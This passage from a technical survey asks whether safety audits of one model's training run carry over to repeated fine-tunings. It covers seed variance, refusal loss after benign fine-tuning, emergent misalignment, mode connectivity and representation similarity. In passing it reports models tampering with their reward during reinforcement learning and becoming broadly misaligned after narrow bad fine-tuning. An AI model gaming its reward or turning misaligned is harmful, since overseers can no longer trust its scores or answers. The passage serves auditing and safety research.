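which is 37% for a thousand attempts. In the other 63% of runs, the model tampers at least once, gets a high score and becomes more likely to tamper again, so the next batch of attempts contains more tampering to reward. Over ten thousand attempts, nearly every run would come across the trick. Chance therefore matters most for behaviours that are rare compared with the number of attempts. It also matters when the first successful strategy crowds out the others, because training puts little pressure on a model that already gets full marks.

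Some reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, the reward model. The reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, predicts which answers people would prefer. Two reward models trained with different random seeds could be equally accurate on ordinary answers but score unusual ones differently. Reinforcement learning would then push each language model towards the unusual answers that its own reward model overrates.

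The correlation of 0.984 doesn't show whether two reinforcement learning runs would produce similar models. Chang and colleagues used a method that learns from a fixed list of preferred and rejected answers, and they left out the two reinforcement learning stages of the procedure they were following. Measuring the difference between two such runs also takes care. Given the evaluation noise that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found, a 10-point gap between two reasoning models on a short mathematics test may have nothing to do with training.

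### Equal accuracy, different rules

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the classic demonstration that the random seed affects the result of fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

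On 9,815 new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right about 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong about 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models rely on a shortcut, which is to treat one sentence as following from another if they share the same words. The shortcut always fails when subject and object are swapped, since "The judge thanked the clerk" doesn't imply "The clerk thanked the judge." On these pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. Accuracy varied widely in the sixth, where the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first.

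The narrow range on the ordinary test is about what independent errors would produce. Two models disagree on a fraction $d$ = 6.9% of the $n$ test pairs, so the formula $\sqrt{d/2n}$ gives a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. The best and worst of 100 draws from a bell curve are about five standard deviations apart, or 0.9 points here, and the actual range was 1.2. Errors on the swapped sentences are not independent and don't cancel out, because a model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all of those sentences wrong.

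McCoy and colleagues think the likely cause is that training can settle on many solutions that fit the data equally well. The shortcut seldom gives wrong answers on ordinary sentence pairs, so training does little to remove it. An auditor who checked one of these models on swapped sentences would have learned little about how the other 99 handle them, even though all 100 had almost the same score on the standard test.

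### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

A similar problem affects refusals when the fine-tuning data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

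Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The gap between seeds was widest for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset. The model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests, and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

Some of that gap is luck in sampling the answers. If a model had the same 77.5% chance of fulfilling each of the 440 requests, its measured score would have a standard deviation of

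$$\sqrt{\frac{0.775 \times 0.225}{440}} \approx 0.020$$

and the highest and lowest of five scores would typically be 4.6 points apart. Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes this noise smaller. The 9-point gap is therefore probably in part a real difference between the models. But it is also the most extreme result from two models, two datasets and five checkpoints, so it overstates what a new seed usually does.

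An auditor could generalize the finding that fine-tuning on this data weakens refusals, but not how much it weakens them. Even some comparisons within the study depended on the seed. Llama's average harmfulness was higher when it sampled answers more randomly, but the ranges for the two sampling settings overlapped so much that testing a single fine-tuned model could have shown the opposite.

The content of the answers affected harmfulness more than fine-tuning itself did. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it was far less harmful than when they used the human-written answers. Results from open models may not apply to commercial services. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface made it less harmful, which they attribute to safety measures that OpenAI applies during or after fine-tuning.

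### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that those models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

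Published results show little about how much this rate varies between seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports only the means. Nadaf pooled three seeds and found that 27.7% of answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. The interval's unit of sampling is the prompt, so it describes how the rate might change with different questions, not with another fine-tuning run.

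Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a direct test. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training, and looked for a run that fitted the bad advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The largest advantage they found shrank as they asked more questions, as it would if it were mostly measurement noise. For this model and dataset, misalignment depended mainly on how closely the model had fitted the bad advice. This suggests that misalignment would vary only modestly between seeds, although changing the learning rate schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

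Some evidence suggests that separate fine-tunings can change a model in similar ways internally. In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from the activations of models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. The directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Nadaf likewise found a similarity of 0.90 between separately fine-tuned models, compared with 0.11 for a control.

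To look for shared components, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned copies of a three-billion-parameter model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random rankings would put an average of only about 0.001 heads ($5^3/368^2$) in all three lists. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the finance model, but only from 39% to 23% in the medical one. These rates come from just nine prompts.

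Separate fine-tunings may converge because they start from the same model and all use something already in it. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the pretrained and instruction-tuned model identical text, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one. The differences in activations lay in a few directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout a later fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This result needs some caution because removing the directions blocked not only the broad misalignment but also the narrow behaviour in the training data.

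Fine-tuned copies of the same original model can learn different directions for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from copies trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.28%. An auditor who relied on the insecure-code direction to make the medical model safer would therefore have more than tripled its rate of misaligned answers.

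Repeated runs of the same fine-tuning use the same data in the same format, so their directions should be at least as similar as those from fine-tuning on two different kinds of bad advice. This is an inference, because the bad-advice comparisons changed the dataset and did not isolate the effect of the seed. They also used supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

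Small changes to the data can matter as much as its subject. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. A developer who regenerates the answers in a dataset before fine-tuning again may therefore not be repeating the same training procedure.

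### Pretraining against fine-tuning

To separate the two sources of variation, researchers pretrain several models and fine-tune each one several times. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, did this with 25 pretrained BERT models and five fine-tunings of each. If $P_{ij}$ is the score of fine-tuning $j$ of pretrained model $i$, then

$$P_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of the pretraining run and $b_{ij}$ the effect of the fine-tuning. The spread among fine-tunings of one pretrained model gives the variance of $b$. With $k$ fine-tunings each, the averages of the pretrained models have variance $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2/k$, from which $\sigma_a^2$ follows by subtraction.

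The older results seem to contradict the jailbreak experiment, in which the pretraining run mattered far more than the safety-training seed. Chang and colleagues report that in sets of BERT models, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), which used ten pretraining seeds and five fine-tunings of each, found that fine-tuning seeds caused more variance in larger models. In *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a study of BERT-style models for images and text, changing either seed could move scores by a point or more.

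Part of the conflict comes from comparing different properties. The safety-training seed hardly changed which jailbreaks worked, but it had more effect on how often they worked overall. Among models with the same corpus, it accounted for about 37% of the variance in average failure rate (19 of the 51 percentage points not due to the corpus), although this estimate is rough. In BERT models, task predictions depended more on the fine-tuning seed than on the pretraining seed, but Chang and colleagues cite work in which measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed.

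BERT was also unstable to fine-tune. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) attributes this partly to optimisation problems and partly to runs that fit the training data almost perfectly but score differently on new examples. On a paraphrase recognition task, Jordan found a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 points for the smaller BERT and 2.24 for the larger. For the smaller model, the best 15% of seeds on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another, so most of the spread was noise. The larger model's good and bad runs were more consistent across the two sets, which suggests real differences in quality. Researchers have confirmed the instability but have not tested whether it explains the contrast with refusals, since none of the BERT models had learned to refuse anything.

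Another possible explanation is that seeds matter most for behaviour that the fine-tuning data does little to constrain. The safety data of Chang and colleagues included jailbreaks, although they removed test prompts that overlapped with it. The training data of McCoy and colleagues seldom penalised the word-sharing shortcut, and that of Fraser and colleagues had no safety examples. This explanation fits all three experiments, but they differ in so many other ways that it remains a conjecture. Another untested explanation is that BERT fine-tuning adds a random new output layer, which the safety training didn't need.

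The choice of safety data and the size of the model are less likely explanations, since the pretraining run still mattered when Chang and colleagues varied them. To settle the question, researchers could fine-tune each of the 75 pretrained models from that experiment with several seeds on two tasks, classifying sentence pairs and refusing harmful requests. They could then compare, for each task, the variance due to the pretraining run with the variance due to the fine-tuning seed.

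### When an audit survives a repeated fine-tuning

An auditor can reuse most findings after a repeated fine-tuning if the developer started from the same saved weights and used the same fixed examples, and those examples directly train the audited behaviour. The starting weights must be identical. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which versions of one model that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

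Broad findings are more likely than narrow ones to hold when safety training is repeated. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one of Chang and colleagues' models, repeating the safety training reversed the order only 2.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a new pretraining run. But the most effective of the 91 templates stayed the most effective in only 67% of repeats.

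A finding about an average failure rate needs a margin to allow for variation between repeats. If the safety-training seed accounts for 37% of the variance behind the typical 3.4-point gap between a single model and its corpus average, it contributes a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The gap between two repeats then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1$, or about 3 points. For models like these, if the audited model's failure rate was below a limit by at least 6 points, or about two standard deviations, a repeat should also be below the limit. The auditor should test the new checkpoint if the margin was smaller, if the fine-tuning data doesn't cover the behaviour in question, or if the repeat included reinforcement learning.

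## Testing whether two runs are connected in weight space

An auditor who compares two models' answers can find only the differences that the chosen prompts expose. McCoy and colleagues needed specially written sentence pairs to find out how much each of their BERT models relied on a shortcut. Comparing the models' weights might expose such a difference using ordinary data, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess what to test for.

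Researchers test whether two runs are connected by mixing their weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the models are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has found. If the loss rises along the way, a loss barrier separates them. The distance between the two sets of weights is too crude a test, because reordering a model's hidden units changes the distance but not the function the model computes.

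### Measuring a loss barrier

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two models with the same architecture, and let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a fixed set of data. The mixture $(1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B$ moves in a straight line from the first model to the second as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two models:

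$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

The test has four steps:

1. Measure the loss of both checkpoints on the same held-out data.
2. For evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, mix each weight of the first model with the weight in the same position in the second, and measure the loss of the resulting model.
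3. Subtract the average loss of the two original models from the highest loss found.
4. If the result is well above zero and the runs started from different weights, reorder the second model's hidden units to match the first's, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured error rates instead of loss at 30 values of $\lambda$, and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. A coarse grid can miss a narrow rise. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test of language models, which used a grid of 21 points.

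The formula can give a positive barrier even when there is no bump on the line, if one model is much better than the other. For example, if the losses are 1 and 3 and the loss rises at a constant rate between them, the formula gives a barrier of 1. A common variant subtracts $(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)+\lambda L(\theta_B)$ from the loss at each point, which gives zero here.

### Why identical networks can have a barrier

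The network $A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the first section returns its input, and so does a copy with the two hidden units swapped. Yet the average of the two has no working units at all:

| | Into unit 1 | Out of unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network $A$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped copy | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the line, the mixture returns $(1-2\lambda)^2x$. A quarter of the way along, it returns $x/4$, and halfway, it returns 0 for every input. If the loss is the squared error and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging removes this barrier.

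In a larger network, a permutation matrix $P$ does the reordering. It rearranges the weights and biases going into a layer, and its transpose rearranges the weights coming out to match:

$$W'_\ell = PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell = Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that the units in a network with three layers of 512 units can be reordered within their layers in about $10^{3498}$ ways without changing the function the network computes. The random starting weights determine which ordering a run ends up near, so two runs will almost never have their units in the same order. In *Learned, Then Lost*, the raw activations of two language models that differed only in seed had median cosine similarities between −0.0004 and 0.0042, so knowing what a unit did in one model did not help predict what the unit in the same position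 did in the other.

Reordering can't remove every barrier between equivalent networks. Suppose a copy of $A$ multiplies the weights into both units by $s$ and divides the weights out of them by $s$. The copy still returns $x$, but its average with $A$ returns

$$\frac{(1+s)(1+1/s)}{4}\,x$$

which is $1.125x$ for $s = 2$ and about $25.5x$ for $s = 100$. The barrier grows without limit, although nothing about the function has changed. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, also derive cases where it is unbounded. A large barrier between independently trained models is therefore no evidence of a difference until the tester has dealt with these symmetries.

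### Curved paths

Two groups discovered in 2018 that a curved path can avoid the barrier. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights. Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten categories. They then added a bend to the line and repeatedly picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and moved the bend to reduce it. A single bend was enough to keep the error almost constant from one network to the other.

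*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) also found almost flat paths between classifiers. It used a method from chemistry that treats the path as a chain of points and pushes each one towards lower loss. Finding a path took about as much computation as training one more network.

For an auditor, a curved path is weak evidence that two runs are alike. Researchers have found such paths between many kinds of networks, including pairs that make clearly different errors. In Draxler and colleagues' larger architectures, at most 70% of the images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another. The models along a path differ too. Garipov and colleagues found that combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a point 40% of the way along the path reduced the error as much as combining the two endpoints. A straight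 path is a stricter test because the tester can't bend it around a barrier.

### Forked runs

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths typically appear either when runs share an early part of their training or when someone has aligned their symmetries. Frankle and colleagues established the first case with a fork experiment. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the barrier between the finished copies and repeated the experiment for many values of $k$.

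When they forked at the very start, only a small network for recognising handwritten digits had no barrier. For the others, the error halfway rose to the level of guessing, even though the copies had the same starting weights. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared a little training:

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
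| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether the result arose because copies that fork later have less time to move apart. They gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the fork, however late it came. The barriers were the same, so the result depended on the state of the network at the fork.

Two copies connected by a straight path can still give different answers. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, sharing the first 10% of training hardly reduced the variation between image classifiers. If those classifiers became connected by a straight path as early in training as ResNet-20 did, connected copies can disagree on nearly as many images as unconnected ones.

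### Matching hidden units

The other way to get a straight path is to align runs that share no training. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that suitably reordering hidden units would remove the barrier between most solutions that ordinary training finds. The formal version, given in *REPAIR* (2022), applies only to sufficiently wide networks (those with many units per layer). If the conjecture holds, connectivity between separate runs is "hidden rather than absent" (*Model Merging*, 2026).

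*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates weaker and stronger forms of the conjecture. In the weak form, any two networks can be connected by reordering the neurons of one, but the reordering may be different for each pair. In a strong form, a single reordering of each network connects all of them to each other. An auditor with many runs could align each run once to a common reference only if this strong form is true.

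Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to reorder one model's units to match another's. The first runs both models on the same data and pairs the units in each layer whose activations are most alike. The second pairs units by their weights and needs no data. Because reordering one layer affects the next, finding the best pairing by weights is computationally intractable for deep networks. The method instead improves the pairing one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third adjusts the reordering to reduce the loss of the averaged model. It gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

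All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 when the networks were much wider than usual, but a barrier remained at the standard width. On ImageNet, weight matching reduced the barrier by 67%. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) also found large barriers after matching between ResNet-20 networks of standard and double width.

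A barrier that remains after reordering has at least three possible explanations. The two networks may really work differently, they may be equivalent in a way that reordering can't undo, or the search may have missed a good reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that any realistically wide network has too many possible reorderings to rule out the last explanation.

Averaging can also raise the loss by itself. If two paired units have inputs with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

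$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

If corresponding units in two networks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them removes a quarter of their variance in one layer, and only about 6% would remain if this repeated over ten layers. *REPAIR* found that units in the deeper layers of averaged networks become nearly constant, and it removes part of the loss barrier by restoring their usual variation. An auditor who skips this correction could mistake a side effect of averaging for a difference between the runs.

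### Width

Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as two-layer networks get wider, a pattern called double descent.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) showed that very wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy without reordering their units. Averaging pairs of ResNet-20 networks 32 times the usual width lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching any units and by 5.1 points with weight matching. Accuracy stayed high even when one network's units were shuffled at random before averaging. These results count against the earlier assumption that width helps because wider networks offer more reorderings to choose from.

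This works because the averaged network acts as if both originals were running side by side. At layer $\ell$, its activations are close to

$$\lambda^{\ell} f_\ell(x;\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)^{\ell} f_\ell(x;\theta_B)$$

in Ito and colleagues' notation, where $\lambda$ is the share of the first model and $f_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the output of layer $\ell$. Each model's signal passes through its own share of the weights, and the other model's weights barely affect it. Halfway between the models, both signals halve at every layer. The shrinking leaves the order of the possible answers unchanged but makes the network less confident, so Ito and colleagues rescale the final outputs before measuring the loss. The effect disappears when they weaken weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

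Two such networks can have no barrier between them even if they use separate mechanisms that don't interfere with each other. Matching can still find real correspondences, though. Kiss and colleagues mixed 10% of a matched network into another at 16 times the usual width, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Mixing without matching lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect.

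### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more symmetries than a simple network. Each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector of activations. Rotating this vector leaves the output unchanged if every layer's weights rotate with it. Reordering the attention heads, or transforming the weights inside each head in ways that cancel out, also leaves the output unchanged.

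Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended weight matching to these symmetries. They then went further and trained the transformations of both models to reduce the loss of the mixtures. Each model still computes the same function afterwards. Their barriers for pairs of open language models, measured on Wikipedia text, were:

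| Pair | No matching | Weight matching | Trained matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

Matching by weights alone barely helped, and sometimes made the barrier larger. Trained matching removed most of it, but these numbers overstate how well connected the models are. Li and Shen also trained the transformations on Wikipedia text, so the mixtures could adapt to it. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 13 for both original models, 9.7 for a mixture with 10% of the second model, 15.7 at 50%, and 9.8 at 90%. Measured from the two low points, the rise in loss is about 0.48, compared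 with the reported 0.18.

The mixtures also answered questions less accurately, a decline that the Wikipedia loss didn't reflect. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original one-billion-parameter Pythia scored 83.9% and the matched mixture scored 64.4%. On PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reported a more negative result. When its transformers started from entirely different weights, it found straight low-loss paths between them only on small datasets. It found none on ImageNet or three large text datasets, despite a wide search over orderings of the attention heads. The results probably differ because of the matching method, since Li and Shen also found little benefit until they trained the transformations. However, none of Li and Shen's language-model results isolates the effect of the seed. In each Pythia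 pair, for example, one model was trained on data with duplicates and the other on the same data with duplicates removed.

### From a barrier to a mechanism

The best evidence that a barrier can reveal a difference in mechanism comes from the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues. Earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, as the fork experiments would suggest. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the BERT models were too in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They took the five models that did best on sentence pairs designed to expose the word-sharing shortcut and the five that did worst, and measured the loss on ordinary sentence pairs along the straight lines between the models' weights.

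Pairs of good models and pairs of bad models had little or no barrier between them, but a good model and a bad one tended to have a large barrier between them. The models fell into separate low-loss regions, or basins. Models in the smaller basin mostly ignored word order, while those in the larger one were sensitive to sentence structure but often relied on a different shortcut based on it. A model's basin predicted its accuracy on the shortcut test much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

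Juneja and colleagues sorted the models using the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap. This measure would count the full rise in Li and Shen's mixtures. Juneja and colleagues found similar basins for models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. During fine-tuning on that task, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the other basin, but those well inside a basin became more firmly established there. A developer might therefore be able to tell before training ends which strategy a run will adopt.

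Differences in unit order probably don't explain these barriers. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, and when Juneja and colleagues applied a matching method from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, it kept the units in their original order. The method could have missed a better reordering. Models in different basins also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, so a barrier may partly reflect how well each model learned the task, in addition to which rule it learned.

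Lubana and colleagues (2023) found a similar link, which Zhao and colleagues summarise as a lack of linear connectivity indicating that two models rely on different attributes of the input. A barrier between two fine-tunings of the same checkpoint gives an auditor good reason to suspect different mechanisms. It is much weaker evidence if the models were pretrained separately, because swapped units, rescaled weights or a failed search can produce the same barrier.

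The opposite inference, from a missing barrier to a shared mechanism, fails even in a simple case. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the two cues $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. One run learns the weights $(1, 0)$ and the other learns $(0, 1)$. Every mixture predicts

$$(1-\lambda)x_1 + \lambda x_2$$

which is correct on all the data, so there is no barrier. Yet the first model uses only the first cue and the second model only the second. They will disagree as soon as the cues do.

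A zero barrier also doesn't guarantee that the hidden units match. Every mixture of the networks $A$ and $B$ from the first section returns $x$, so the barrier between them is zero even though their units switch on at different points.

A missing barrier was informative among the BERT models because many other pairs had one, but it is much less informative when nearly every pair lacks one. Li and Shen also matched two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on different data, one on educational web pages and the other on a general collection of text called the Pile, and the barrier fell from 7.50 to 0.55. Before treating a low barrier as evidence that two runs are alike, an auditor should apply the same procedure to a pair already known to behave differently. If that pair also has a low barrier, the test can't detect the difference between them.

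### Cost for large language models

Testing two fine-tunings of one checkpoint takes little compute. It requires the weights of both models and 20 or 30 measurements of the loss, but no matching or further training. An outside auditor who can only send prompts can't run it. The result could help decide how thoroughly to retest a model after its fine-tuning is repeated. A barrier between the old and new versions would justify a full behavioural audit, but finding no barrier wouldn't justify skipping the tests for particular requests, since the experiments on BERT covered sentence classification and not refusals.

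Matching separately pretrained models takes additional compute. Li and Shen needed four GPUs for about a day, or roughly 100 GPU-hours, to match two models of around seven billion parameters. That is less than 1% of the GPU time that each of Madaan and colleagues' training runs took at that size, though the comparison is rough because the GPUs may differ. Present matching methods are of little use for an audit. Mixtures of the matched models performed much worse than the original models on SciQ and PIQA, and a low barrier after so much optimisation doesn't show that the two runs refuse the same requests or share the same circuits.

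## Comparing internal representations and circuits across runs

An auditor can compare the mechanisms of two runs by giving both models the same inputs and comparing their activations, without matching their weights. This is difficult because separate runs use different coordinates.

Researchers get around this by comparing how each model's activations for different inputs relate to one another. If one model has similar activations for two questions about explosives and very different ones for a question about cooking, an auditor can check whether the other model does too. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change these relations.

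### Similarity without shared coordinates

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities, one for each model. To build model $A$'s table, subtract its average activation from every activation, and let $K^A_{ij}$ be the inner product of the results for inputs $i$ and $j$. Do the same for model $B$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^A_{ij}\,K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

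The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and it falls towards 0 as they have less in common.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, each model has a list of the $k$ other inputs with the closest activations. The overlap is the fraction of entries the two lists share, averaged over all inputs.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose each model represents six images with a single number:

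| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Ship 1 | Ship 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Run 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

CKA equals the squared correlation between the rows when each input has one number, so here it is $(33.5/65.5)^2$, or 0.26. But every image has the same nearest neighbour in both runs, so the overlap is perfect for $k=1$. It drops to one half for $k=2$, because the second neighbour comes from another category and the runs order the categories differently.

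Suppose one run places four cooking requests at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and four chemistry requests at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and another run swaps the middle two requests in each group. No request keeps its nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is zero, but CKA is 0.999 because the gap between the two subjects dominates the calculation. If dangerous and harmless chemistry questions differ much less than chemistry and cooking do, two runs can disagree about which chemistry questions are dangerous and still have a CKA close to 1.

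Both measures also omit what the rest of the model does with the activations. In the first section, changing one sign in network $A$ changed its function but not its hidden units, so the agreement between the two versions would be perfect by either measure.

Even unrelated models score above zero on similarity measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for two independent sets of activations with $d$ dimensions, measured on $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 1,000 independent dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.001 for ten neighbours. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This raises the score further, especially for deeper models, which have more pairs of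 layers to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one model's inputs to break the pairing, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search over layers. They do this many times and set the zero point near the top of the resulting chance scores. An auditor who only ranks pairs of runs from one recipe doesn't need the correction, because those runs have the same width and depth. Testing the claim that larger models converge more than smaller ones does require it.

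### When equal outputs imply equal representations

Under some conditions, two models with the same outputs must also have the same final representations, up to a linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models that compute the probability of an output $y$ as

$$p(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

In a typical language model, $f(x)$ is the vector of activations just before the final layer, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the token $y$. Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. Both models then give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens $a$ and $b$. Taking logarithms gives

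$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

This is one linear equation for each pair of tokens. If the activations have $M$ dimensions, then $M$ pairs that point in sufficiently different directions determine one vector completely from the other, so

$$f'(x) = A\,f(x)$$

with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every input. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough different outputs the diversity condition. Language models meet it easily, because they have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. The networks $A$ and $B$ from the first section don't meet it. They have two hidden units but only one output, and one equation isn't enough to determine two numbers.

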